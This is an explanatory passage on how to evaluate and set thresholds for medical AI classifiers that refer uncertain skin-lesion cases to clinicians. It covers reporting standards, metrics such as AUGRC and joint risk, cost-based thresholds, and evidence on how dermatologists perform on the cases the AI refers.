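Blood tests and scans also produce results that are neither positive nor negative, and statisticians have long argued about how to count them. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews the methods and distinguishes uninterpretable results, such as a scan too blurred to read, from intermediate ones, which fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. Most of the cases an AI model refers to clinicians are intermediate.

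An intermediate result can be informative. In the example, a lesion's chance of being melanoma rises from 10% to 16.7% when the model gives no diagnosis. Discarding these cases also leaves mainly patients who clearly have the disease or clearly don't, which makes the test look more accurate than it would be in practice. Researchers call this spectrum bias.

The simplest remedy is to give refused cases their own row, which turns the usual two-by-two table into a three-by-two table.

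| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI calls melanoma | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| AI calls not melanoma | 2 | 610 | 612 |
| AI refuses | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Stahlmann and colleagues describe two further measures that can be calculated from such a table. The first is the test yield, which is the same as coverage and is 70% here. The second is an odds ratio that compares how often the test is inconclusive in people with and without the disease. Here the odds of refusal are 50 to 50 for a melanoma and 250 to 650 for any other lesion, so the ratio is 2.6.

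A reader with this table can also see how much the reported accuracy depends on what one assumes about the refused cases.

| How the analysis counts refused lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 96% | 93.8% |
| All wrong (intention-to-diagnose) | 48% | 67.8% |
| All melanoma | 98% | 67.8% |
| All not melanoma | 48% | 95.6% |
| By the clinicians' diagnoses | 88% | 87.2% |

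Intention-to-diagnose analysis counts an inconclusive result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it to guard against overestimating accuracy. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) took this approach when testing ChatGPT on 300 growths on or near the ovaries. Its main analysis counted inconclusive answers as errors, and a secondary analysis left them out.

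Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that the intention-to-diagnose approach can give misleadingly low figures. In their reanalysis of 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, leaving out the unreadable scans gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.4%, while intention-to-diagnose gave 91.7% and 76.2%. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends on whether the patient has the disease, but not on what the scan would have shown, leaving those scans out gives the right sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, with a tenth of results missing in this way, intention-to-diagnose underestimated both by about 12%.

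This condition requires the AI to be equally sensitive on retained and refused melanomas. That is plausible when a scan fails because the patient moved, but almost necessarily false when a model refuses a case because its score is close to the threshold. In the example, the AI finds 96% of the retained melanomas and would find only 74% of the refused ones. Ma and colleagues' defense of leaving cases out therefore doesn't apply to refusals based on uncertainty, though it might apply to those caused by a random camera fault.

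Intention-to-diagnose analysis doesn't describe referral well either. The clinic's sensitivity would be 48% only if clinicians missed every melanoma referred to them. The figure is best read as the share of all melanomas that the AI finds without help, which is useful when a developer claims to save clinicians work.

### What the reporting rules require

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of diagnostic accuracy should report. Several are directly relevant to refusal. Researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results and which thresholds they set in advance. They should also include a diagram of how patients moved through the study, a table of test results against true diagnoses, and confidence intervals. The items specify what to report but leave the method of analysis to the researchers.

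Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items for studies of AI. Under the new checklist, for example, authors should report whether the disease is as common in the test data as in the model's intended patients, which would make a reader wary of a melanoma test set that is nearly half melanomas. The item on indeterminate results is unchanged from the 2015 STARD checklist, and no item mentions refusal or coverage by name. Authors could satisfy the item on indeterminate results by stating that they excluded uncertain cases, although the flow diagram and the table of results should then show how many.

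Many authors don't follow the reporting rules. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022) examined 114 accuracy studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included a table of test results against true diagnoses. These studies came out before STARD-AI, so they don't show how well it works.

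### Generalized risk

Machine learning researchers have their own remedy, generalized risk, which divides the errors on retained cases by the total number of cases, including those the AI refused. In the 1,000-lesion example, the AI's error rate on retained cases is 42/700, or 6.0%, but its generalized risk is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. The 6.0% is the relevant figure for a patient who has received a diagnosis from the AI. Before the lesion is photographed, a patient has a 4.2% chance of getting a wrong diagnosis that no clinician checks.

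Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, plot generalized risk against coverage and take the area under the curve, which they call AUGRC. It is the average, over all levels of coverage, of the share of cases that the model gets wrong without refusing them. Equivalently, if one picks two cases at random, AUGRC is the probability that the first is misdiagnosed and the model is more confident about it than about the second, with ties split evenly. Lower is better, and the formula is:

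AUGRC = (1 − F) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the model's accuracy on all cases, and F is the probability that a correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a wrong one. Koole and colleagues' deep ensemble had an accuracy of 92.6% and an F of 0.889, giving an AUGRC of about 0.010. At the same accuracy, uncertainty scores unrelated to errors would give 0.037, and a perfect ranking would give 0.003. The ensemble's ranking therefore achieved almost four-fifths of the possible improvement over unrelated scores.

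Traub and colleagues object to the ordinary risk-coverage curve mainly because its area depends too heavily on a few confident errors. At very low coverage there are so few retained cases that one error makes the error rate very high. In a test set of 1,000 lesions, an error in the model's most confident diagnosis adds about eleven times as much to the ordinary area as an error halfway down the ranking, but only about twice as much to AUGRC. They raise the same objection to curves that plot AUC on retained cases, such as Pugnana and Ruggieri's.

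This affects which method ranks first. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one set of everyday photographs, one method scored better than another on the ordinary area even though it was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The more accurate method scored worse because of a handful of its 446 errors, which it made confidently on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Pathologists often disagree about melanoma in situ, so a few disputed labels could decide a comparison of melanoma models in the same way.

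A confident error is dangerous in a clinic because the model will retain it at almost any threshold. AUGRC counts such an error at every level of coverage at which the model retains it. Like the ordinary area, AUGRC usually weights all errors equally, but Traub and colleagues allow other definitions of an error, so developers could give missed melanomas more weight.

### Counting the clinicians' errors

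At any one level of coverage, generalized risk still treats refusal as free, so a model that refused every lesion would score a perfect zero. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, solve this by adding the clinicians' errors, also as a share of all cases:

Joint risk = (AI's errors on retained cases + clinicians' errors on referred cases) / all cases

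In the 1,000-lesion example, the combined error rate of the AI and the clinicians is 4.2% + 8.5% = 12.7%. Plotting this rate against coverage, the share of lesions the AI keeps, gives the joint risk-coverage curve. At 100% coverage, the curve shows the AI's error rate alone, and at 0% it shows the clinicians'. If the uncertainty scores were random, the curve would be a straight line between these two points. Useful scores make it dip below that line, and its lowest point shows how much referral gives the lowest combined error rate.

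Drawing this curve requires clinicians' diagnoses of the same cases, which few datasets include. Konuk and colleagues used ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients at 20 centers in eight countries, all with a tissue diagnosis. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the images, about 14 for each patient. The team trained seven types of model and tested them on 278 patients, and also on images from hospitals and ultrasound machines that were not in the training data.

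For every type of model, the best combination of AI and doctors outperformed both the AI alone and the doctors alone. On images from unfamiliar machines, the combined F1 score was about 4% higher than either achieved alone, and the doctors needed 75% less time. Both the doctors and the AI made more errors on cases where the AI was uncertain, but the doctors' error rate rose less steeply, so they did better than the AI on its most uncertain cases.

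Beyond a certain point, referring more cases made the results worse, because the AI diagnosed the additional cases better than clinicians did. In the 1,000-lesion example, suppose the clinic refers another 200 lesions, of which the AI would misdiagnose 15 and clinicians would misdiagnose 30. Total errors rise from 127 to 142, but the error rate on the AI's retained cases falls from 6.0% to 5.4%. If only retained cases were reported, the change would look like an improvement.

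The share of patients the AI retained at its peak F1 score varied widely. It was 95% for an ordinary network after temperature scaling and 60% for an ensemble of jointly trained networks. The models needed more help from doctors at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit unfamiliar data.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. For each type of model, the team reported the uncertainty score with the lowest joint risk at any threshold, and they measured peak performance at the best coverage. Both choices favor the combined system, especially because there were only 278 test patients. The doctors assessed every patient in the study, and they might judge differently in a clinic if they knew that the AI had refused the case.

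The study also offers some evidence that scores on retained cases alone can favor the wrong model. On familiar hospitals, the best method by area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve scored 0.067, against 0.079 for an ordinary network (lower is better). But the ordinary network did slightly better when combined with doctors, with an area under the joint F1 curve of 0.394 against 0.390. That gap is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the choice of uncertainty method made little difference once doctors were involved.

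### What retained-only scores are good for

A drawback of whole-pathway results is that they depend on the clinicians. A model that looks useful beside one group of doctors could look useless beside a more skilled group. A developer comparing a new uncertainty score with an old one needs a measure that excludes this variation. Retained-only results provide it, as long as the developer tests both scores on the same images at the same coverage.

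Albzour and Lam make this argument with their two models for cervical cells, which were about equally accurate. The averaged model was less well calibrated than the single network, with a calibration error of 3.4% against 2.5%, but it was better at ranking its errors in all five rounds of testing. That ranking determines how many mistakes a given amount of referral removes.

Retained-only results are also much easier to obtain. A researcher can test an uncertainty score on public ISIC images in an afternoon, while a study like Konuk and colleagues' needs dozens of doctors. It makes sense to use retained-only results to rule out uncertainty scores that perform poorly, then recruit doctors to test the few that remain. The results are misleading when authors present them as the accuracy patients would get.

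### What a paper should report

A paper that tests refusal on archived images can provide every item listed below except the last, and most of this information fits in two tables.

- **A three-by-two table.** It shows how many melanomas and how many other lesions the model called melanoma, called not melanoma, and refused. Readers can calculate coverage, prevalence and the refusal rate for each group from these six numbers.
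- **The model's own diagnoses of the refused cases.** These show how well clinicians would have to do for referral to help, and, with the table above, they give the model's accuracy on all cases.
- **The refusal threshold and how the authors chose it.** They should fix it before looking at the test results, or say that they didn't.
- **The number of retained melanomas, with a confidence interval for sensitivity.** A sensitivity of 100% on ten melanomas is weak evidence.
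- **Results across levels of coverage.** Comparisons between models should use the same images and the same coverage, or a summary such as AUGRC, with missed melanomas and false alarms also shown separately.
- **Clinicians' diagnoses of the referred cases, if the paper claims that referral helps patients.** The authors should then give whole-pathway sensitivity and specificity beside those of the AI alone and the clinicians alone, and say whether anyone followed up the patients whom the AI cleared.

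## Why refer uncertain cases to clinicians, and where should the threshold lie?

Referral should give clinicians the cases where letting the model decide alone would risk the most harm. Because a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, these cases often have a melanoma probability well below 50%. A lesion with a 2% chance of melanoma may need a clinician's opinion more than one with a 60% chance, which should probably go straight to biopsy.

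### The safety argument

The argument for referring only uncertain cases depends on five claims, and evidence could contradict any of them:

- A missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary check. The fall in survival once melanoma spreads supports this, though some melanomas would never have become dangerous.
- Specialists don't have time to examine every lesion. If they did, a clinic could have them read everything. Studies of AI triage in real clinics can show how much work it saves.
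- The model's errors are concentrated in its uncertain cases. This was broadly true of Koole and colleagues' ISIC images, where the most uncertain fifth contained nearly three-quarters of the errors. The main evidence against it is the melanomas that models confidently call benign.
- Clinicians diagnose the uncertain cases better than the model does. Doctors did so in Konuk and colleagues' ultrasound study, but for melanoma the test is how well dermatologists judge the lesions that models find hard.
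- The retained cases are safe enough without a clinician. Benchmarks can't establish this, because it depends on what happens to patients after AI triage, which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has already used for skin lesions.

Few researchers dispute that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but many ignore this difference when they evaluate models. In *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, Pereira and Cordeiro (2026) make this criticism of research on training with mislabeled medical images, which relies mostly on measures of accuracy.

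### From Chow's rule to medicine

The theory of refusing uncertain cases began with machines that read printed characters, some of which were too worn or blurred to identify. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. The paper also considered fixing the share of characters the machine may refuse and minimizing its errors. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the tradeoff between the error rate and the refusal rate under the best rule.

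*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form of Chow's rule, in which every error has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of *c*. The model refuses whenever the probability of either class is between *c* and 1 − *c*. This rule deals with ambiguous cases. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish these from novel cases, which need a separate check such as a distance score.

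Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) used tumor diagnosis as an example of a task where a classifier should be able to decline to answer, because mistakes are severe and a reliable answer requires expertise. Leibig and colleagues later showed that uncertainty estimates were useful in detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended that work into a set of tests for a referral system. One test uses 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment from the training images. Another uses images of more severe disease than any in the training set. Both tests score the model only on the images it does not refer.

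Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical AI should be able to say "I don't know". They noted that four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do so. In one of their examples, a simple model estimated two patients' risk of heart disease at 55% and 65%. When they refitted the model on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, the second patient's estimate varied about twice as much as the first's, so they would seek more information about that patient before making a decision. Researchers have since applied the idea to newer kinds of model. *ConfTriage* (2026), for example, uses a large language model to assess lung nodules and refers selected cases to a specialist.

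### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Suppose a missed melanoma costs 50, an unnecessary biopsy costs 1 and a referral costs 0.5. Assume for now that the clinician who receives the case is always right. If *p* is the probability of melanoma, each decision has the following expected cost:

| Decision | Formula | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call benign | 50*p* | 0.25 | 1.00 | 10 | 35 |
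| Refer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biopsy | 1 − *p* | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The model should call a lesion benign when *p* is below 1%, because the expected loss from doing so, 50*p*, is then less than the 0.5 loss from a referral. It should recommend a biopsy when *p* is above 50%, because the expected loss from a biopsy, 1 − *p*, is then also less than 0.5. It should refer everything in between.

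The lower threshold is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a missed melanoma, so doubling the cost of a miss would halve the threshold. The upper threshold depends only on the costs of referral and biopsy. Without referral, the model would switch from "benign" to "biopsy" at a melanoma probability of 1/51, or about 2%, where both decisions have an expected cost of 0.98. Referral helps most at this probability, so if it cost more than 0.98, it would not be worthwhile for any lesion.

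Predictive entropy puts the thresholds in the wrong places because it treats missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies alike. A cutoff of 0.2 bits refers lesions with melanoma probabilities between about 3% and 97%. A lesion at 2% has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the model classifies it as benign. Among 1,000 such lesions, 20 would be melanomas, and classifying them all as benign would produce a total loss of 1,000, compared with 500 for referring them. The cutoff also refers a lesion at 90%, although the expected loss from a biopsy is just 0.1, compared with 0.5 for referral. Lowering the cutoff to 0.08 bits would refer lesions at 1%, but it would also refer almost every obvious melanoma.

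A clinic that finds it hard to assign a cost to a referral may instead cap the average cost of errors on the cases the model keeps, or set a minimum share of cases the model must decide. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the model ranks cases by the expected cost of its own best decision and refers those above a threshold. A clinic with 200 specialist appointments a week could refer the 200 lesions with the highest expected cost, starting with those near 2%. This suits situations where, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) puts it, "the bottleneck is the rate" at which reviewers can work.

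All these rules depend on accurate probabilities, which are hardest to check near a threshold as low as 1%. Among 1,000 validation lesions with a true probability of 1%, the expected number of melanomas is ten, but chance alone could easily produce five or sixteen. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (McKenna and Carse, 2024) modifies temperature scaling to concentrate on the probabilities where a small change would alter the decision. With the costs above, those are near 1% and 50%.

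### Tests with unequal costs

Jacob Carse's thesis, *Deep learning based medical image analysis methods*, points out that most refusal methods treat all errors as equally serious, and tests an alternative on skin lesions. Carse started with SelectiveNet, a neural network with an extra output that learns which images to refuse. After training, Carse discarded that output and instead refused images according to expected cost, which can weight some errors more heavily than others.

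The networks were trained on 2019 ISIC images of melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and moles. When a missed cancer counted the same as a false alarm, the two ways of refusing performed similarly. When it counted 10 or 50 times as much, the expected-cost rule reduced the average cost per retained image by the equivalent of about 0.1 false alarms when the network kept fewer than about 80% of images. Training the network to classify every image worked better than training it to refuse some, even when it later refused many. Even with the right costs, the average cost was higher on four diagnoses that were absent from training.

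Toure and Stephens (2026) made a similar comparison for eye disease in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They ran a model 30 times on each retinal photograph and measured how much its probabilities for the serious grades of disease varied. They divided the variance by twice the average probability, because otherwise rare grades would get low uncertainty scores just for being rare. At 80% coverage, the model classified 30% of the retained serious cases as safe when this score was used to choose which cases to refer, compared with 40% when entropy was used. The improvement is large, but that miss rate would still be unacceptable. The best score also changed when they switched to Monte Carlo dropout, so a clinic couldn't assume that this one would work best with its own model.

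Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, asked dermatologists to set rewards and penalties for right and wrong diagnoses, then trained a model to maximize its reward. Its sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, with no loss of accuracy. But much of this benefit may be available without retraining. In a simpler test where the model could only recommend dismissing or removing a lesion, it recommended removing 68.4% of melanomas with an ordinary 50% threshold, 85.4% with thresholds chosen by experts, and 82.5% after training on their rewards. The last two results did not differ statistically significantly. Only physicians set these values, and patients might weigh a scar against a missed cancer differently.

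### When the clinician can also be wrong

A real clinician will miss some of the referred melanomas and biopsy some harmless lesions. If *s* is the clinician's sensitivity and *t* the specificity, a referral has an expected cost of:

0.5 + 50*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

Pham and colleagues cite pooled figures of 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity for experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy. With those figures, referral is the best choice over a much narrower range of probabilities.

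| Cost of a referral | Clinician always right | Experienced dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% to 50% | 1.6% to 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% to 90% | 0.7% to 9.0% |

The upper threshold falls so far because a biopsy would catch the roughly one in seven melanomas that the dermatologist would dismiss. Even if referral had no cost, lesions with a melanoma probability above about 10% should go straight to biopsy. With a referral cost of 0.5, referral is the best choice for some lesions only if the clinician's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 151%. In the same review, the sum is 167% for experienced dermatologists but only 147.5% for inexperienced ones.

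These calculations assume that the clinician is equally accurate on every lesion and ignores the model's probability. If dermatologists do worse on the lesions that confuse the model, the range is even narrower or disappears. It is wider if they combine the model's probability with their own judgment or have another test available. The exact thresholds matter less than the general result that referral is worthwhile for far fewer lesions when clinicians are imperfect.

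Researchers can also train the model to account for clinicians' mistakes, an approach called learning to defer. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which applies it to the eye disease glaucoma, explains that the human and the AI may make different mistakes, so a team can do better when the model complements the expert's skills instead of duplicating them. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty estimates to this method in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, their system referred 36% of patients, while learning to defer alone referred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96.

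### Other ways to divide the work

Referring uncertain cases is one of several ways to use a clinician's time. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 lesions, including 200 melanomas, into three groups: 7,000 low-risk lesions with 10 melanomas, 2,000 uncertain lesions with 50, and 1,000 high-risk lesions with 140. Clinicians find 86% of the melanomas they see and correctly clear 81% of the other lesions. Each clinician read costs 0.5, and the other costs are as before. Unless otherwise noted in the table, uncertain and high-risk lesions go to biopsy and low-risk ones do not.

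| Who reviews what | Clinician reads | Melanomas missed | Unnecessary biopsies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 2,810 | 3,310 |
| No review, uncertain lesions called benign | 0 | 60 | 860 | 3,860 |
| Clinician decides uncertain lesions | 2,000 | 17 | 1,231 | 3,080 |
| Clinician decides all lesions marked for biopsy | 3,000 | 37 | 534 | 3,860 |
| Clinician decides all lesions called benign | 7,000 | 1 | 4,138 | 7,710 |
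| Clinician decides every lesion | 10,000 | 28 | 1,862 | 8,260 |
| Clinician and AI judge every lesion, second clinician breaks ties | 13,639 | 6 | 1,219 | 8,350 |

Referring the uncertain lesions has the lowest total cost, but its benefit depends on the alternative. Compared with letting the model call them benign, referral finds 43 more melanomas. Compared with sending them all directly to biopsy, it misses seven more melanomas but avoids almost 1,600 unnecessary biopsies.

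Having clinicians review only the lesions marked for biopsy reduces biopsies but also finds fewer melanomas, because clinicians never see the ones the model missed and will overrule some that it found. Having them review only the lesions called benign catches nearly every melanoma, but they have to read 7,000 lesions to find about nine more melanomas, and they order over 1,300 extra biopsies. Reviewing benign calls would make more sense where melanomas are common among the lesions the model clears.

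Having both the clinician and the AI judge every lesion leads to fewer missed melanomas and slightly fewer unnecessary biopsies than referring only the uncertain ones, but it takes nearly seven times as many reads. In this example, it would be the better choice only if a read cost less than about a twentieth as much as an unnecessary biopsy. The case for referring only uncertain lesions therefore depends heavily on specialists being scarce.

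*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-breaker system with the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It used ten datasets, two of them from dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer. Independent judgments with a tie-breaker were 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, and they identified more of the positive cases in every dataset. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. But the tie-breaker rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice. The system also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. These results come from recombining answers that people had already given, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if a clinic adopted the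 system.

Clinicians can also photograph an uncertain lesion again after some months and remove it if it has changed. In one of Barata and colleagues' tests, a model trained with rewards set by experts recommended dismissing, monitoring or removing each of 7,375 lesions on high-risk patients, including 55 very early melanomas. It would have had 34 of the melanomas removed, 11 monitored and 10 dismissed. A rule based on the experts' typical thresholds would have had only 14 removed. But the model would also have had 3,045 harmless lesions monitored, about four in ten.

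Monitoring can lead to more surgery as well as more appointments. Pham and colleagues describe a randomized trial of 315 high-risk adults in which one group had whole-body photography, repeated dermoscopy and remote specialist review every six months. This group had more biopsies and excisions than adults receiving usual care, and their care cost more, but the number of cancers found over two years was similar. The trial tested these measures together on high-risk people, so it doesn't show whether re-photographing a few uncertain lesions would be worthwhile.

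### Workload, delay and extra biopsies

A cautious threshold could create too much work for clinicians by referring most of a clinic's patients. A lower threshold of 1% could do this wherever many harmless lesions score just above it, and Sadib and colleagues' thyroid system did refer most images from an unfamiliar dataset. A clinic can limit the number of referrals and rank cases by expected cost, but the lesions it doesn't refer still need a decision. Under the costs used here, a biopsy would be better than calling a lesion benign for those with more than about a 2% chance of melanoma.

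Waiting for an appointment harms a patient who has melanoma. If that harm equals that of two unnecessary biopsies, it adds 2*p* to the expected harm of a referral. Even with a perfect clinician, the upper threshold then falls from 50% to about 17%, while the lower one hardly moves. Suspicious lesions should therefore skip the queue, and uncertain ones with a low probability can usually wait. Pham and colleagues similarly warn against monitoring a rapidly changing raised lesion instead of removing it. Remote review of dermoscopy images could shorten the wait for an opinion, but they caution that it won't necessarily lead to earlier treatment if the clinics that perform biopsies are full.

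Whether referral causes extra biopsies depends on what would otherwise happen to the uncertain lesions. In the 10,000-lesion example, referral adds about 370 unnecessary biopsies if the model would have called these lesions benign, and avoids far more than that if they would all have been biopsied. Using reflectance confocal microscopy before biopsy can reduce the number of unnecessary biopsies. This test uses a weak laser to show individual cells in the upper skin without cutting it. In a randomized trial that Pham and colleagues cite, adding it to the examination of suspicious lesions reduced the number of harmless lesions removed for each malignant one from 3.7 to 1.8. It requires special equipment and training, so it is more practical for a small group of referred lesions than for every patient.

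## How well do clinicians judge the referred cases?

Clinicians tend to be less accurate on lesions where an AI model is uncertain than on others. At German university hospitals, dermatologists recognized 97% of the melanomas on which an AI was most confident, but only 43% of those on which it was least confident. Whether referral helps therefore depends on who receives the case and what the clinic asks them to decide.

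### A simulation with a fixed accuracy

Mobiny and colleagues had no dermatologists' answers for their HAM10000 test images, so they simulated referral. They ranked the images by uncertainty, let the model choose among seven diagnoses for the less uncertain ones, and assumed a dermatologist would diagnose a fixed share of the rest correctly. They tried shares from 60% to 80%, taken from earlier studies of readers with different amounts of experience.

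When the model referred about 35% of the images to a dermatologist who was 80% accurate, overall accuracy reached almost 90%, compared with 83.6% for the model alone. When the dermatologist was only 60% accurate, the model did better without help.

Referral raises overall accuracy only if the dermatologist is right on more than about two-thirds of the referred images. In the published figures, when the model referred 40 of every 100 images, it was right on 95% of the other 60, or 57. Without referral, it was right on about 84 of all 100, so it would have got about 27 of the 40 referred images right. A dermatologist who is right on 80% of those 40 gets 32, which raises the total to 89, while one who is right on 60% gets 24, which lowers it to 81. A dermatologist who is right on 80% of ordinary images but only two-thirds of the referred ones would leave the total at about 84.

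Mobiny and colleagues acknowledge that referred images may be harder for dermatologists too. The added difficulty probably depends on why the model is uncertain. A dermatologist who has seen hundreds of cases of a disease may easily recognize it even if it was rare in the training images, but cannot supply information that the photograph lacks. A clinician who examines the patient can get more information by feeling the lesion, asking whether it has changed and comparing it with the patient's other moles.

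### Accuracy by experience

Clinicians' accuracy varies too much for a single figure to represent them all. Chen, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type*, pooled 100 studies and separated the results by clinicians' experience. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled only studies that collected dermatologists' diagnoses during actual care.

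The table applies both sets of figures to the 300 referred lesions in the earlier 1,000-lesion example, which included 50 melanomas. The AI would have found 37 of those melanomas (74%) and raised 95 false alarms.

| Who receives the 300 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas found, of 50 | False alarms, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 85.7% | 81.3% | 43 | 47 |
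| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.0% | 69.5% | 39 | 76 |
| Primary care physicians | 49.5% | 91.3% | 25 | 22 |
| Dermatologists in prospective studies | 78.6% | 75.3% | 39 | 62 |

Any of the dermatologists would improve on the AI, although the inexperienced ones would find only two more melanomas. Primary care physicians would miss half the melanomas but raise very few false alarms, so a clinic that tracked only its biopsies might think the arrangement was working well.

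All these figures come from lesions that no model had selected for being difficult, so they are probably too high for referred cases. The prospective estimate is also imprecise. Dermatologists' sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% across the nine studies, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 67.5% to 88.1%, which includes the break-even of 74%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues averaged the results without weighting by study size, so a study with 26 melanomas counted as much as one with 653. They suggest that dermatologists scored better in older studies partly because those studies contained more obvious melanomas.

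As models improve, fewer clinicians can add anything to them. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on cases that included rare and atypical lesions. Each test had 100 cases, each with a close-up, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history. They compared the physicians with PanDerm, a foundation model (one that developers train on a very large and varied set of images before adapting it to particular tasks).

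PanDerm diagnosed 72.2% of cases correctly using the dermoscopic image alone. Physicians with more than ten years of experience averaged 74.2%. Those with three to ten years did about as well as PanDerm, and those with less than three years did worse. An older convolutional neural network diagnosed 56.7% correctly, so almost any physician could have improved on its diagnoses.

When the question is only whether a lesion is malignant, however, LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports that PanDerm had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians, but the experts had the highest sensitivity. PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. An expert could therefore still catch cancers that PanDerm missed, but would probably see them only if PanDerm was uncertain about them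 or the clinic had an expert check PanDerm's benign diagnoses.

*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial melanoma, cites work by Vestergaard and colleagues in which specialists who read dermoscopic images remotely were about as sensitive as those who saw the patient, but less specific. Remote referral may therefore find as many melanomas as a clinic visit but lead to more biopsies.

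### Lesions on which the AI is unsure

The best evidence on referred melanomas comes from the German trial of ADAE, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Dermatologists diagnosed 1,571 suspicious lesions while examining the patients, and pathologists later examined every lesion. The researchers grouped the lesions by five levels of AI confidence.

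| AI confidence | Lesions | Melanomas | Dermatologists' sensitivity | Dermatologists' specificity | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 240 | 67 | 43.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 371 | 107 | 51.4% | 79.2% | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 309 | 140 | 73.6% | 85.2% | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| 4 | 419 | 202 | 78.7% | 83.9% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| 5 (highest) | 232 | 137 | 97.1% | 88.4% | 100% | 95.8% |

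The dermatologists' specificity hardly varied, but their sensitivity fell by more than half between the highest level and the lowest. They recognized 29 of the 67 melanomas in the lowest level, whereas a simulation that applied their overall sensitivity of 73.4% to every lesion would have predicted 49.

Simulating referral with these figures is more realistic than assuming a fixed accuracy for the dermatologists. The next table uses the dermatologists' diagnoses for the referred lesions and the AI's for the others.

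| Lesions referred | Melanomas found, of 653 | False alarms, of 918 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 602 | 300 | 77.7% |
| Level 1 (15%) | 576 | 199 | 82.4% |
| Levels 1 and 2 (39%) | 542 | 129 | 84.7% |
| All | 479 | 158 | 78.9% |

Referring the two lowest levels gives the highest accuracy. It finds 63 more melanomas than the dermatologists working alone and raises 29 fewer false alarms, but it finds 60 fewer melanomas than the AI working alone. Even referring only the lowest level misses 26 more melanomas than the AI alone, while raising 101 fewer false alarms. That is a worse result for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than four false alarms.

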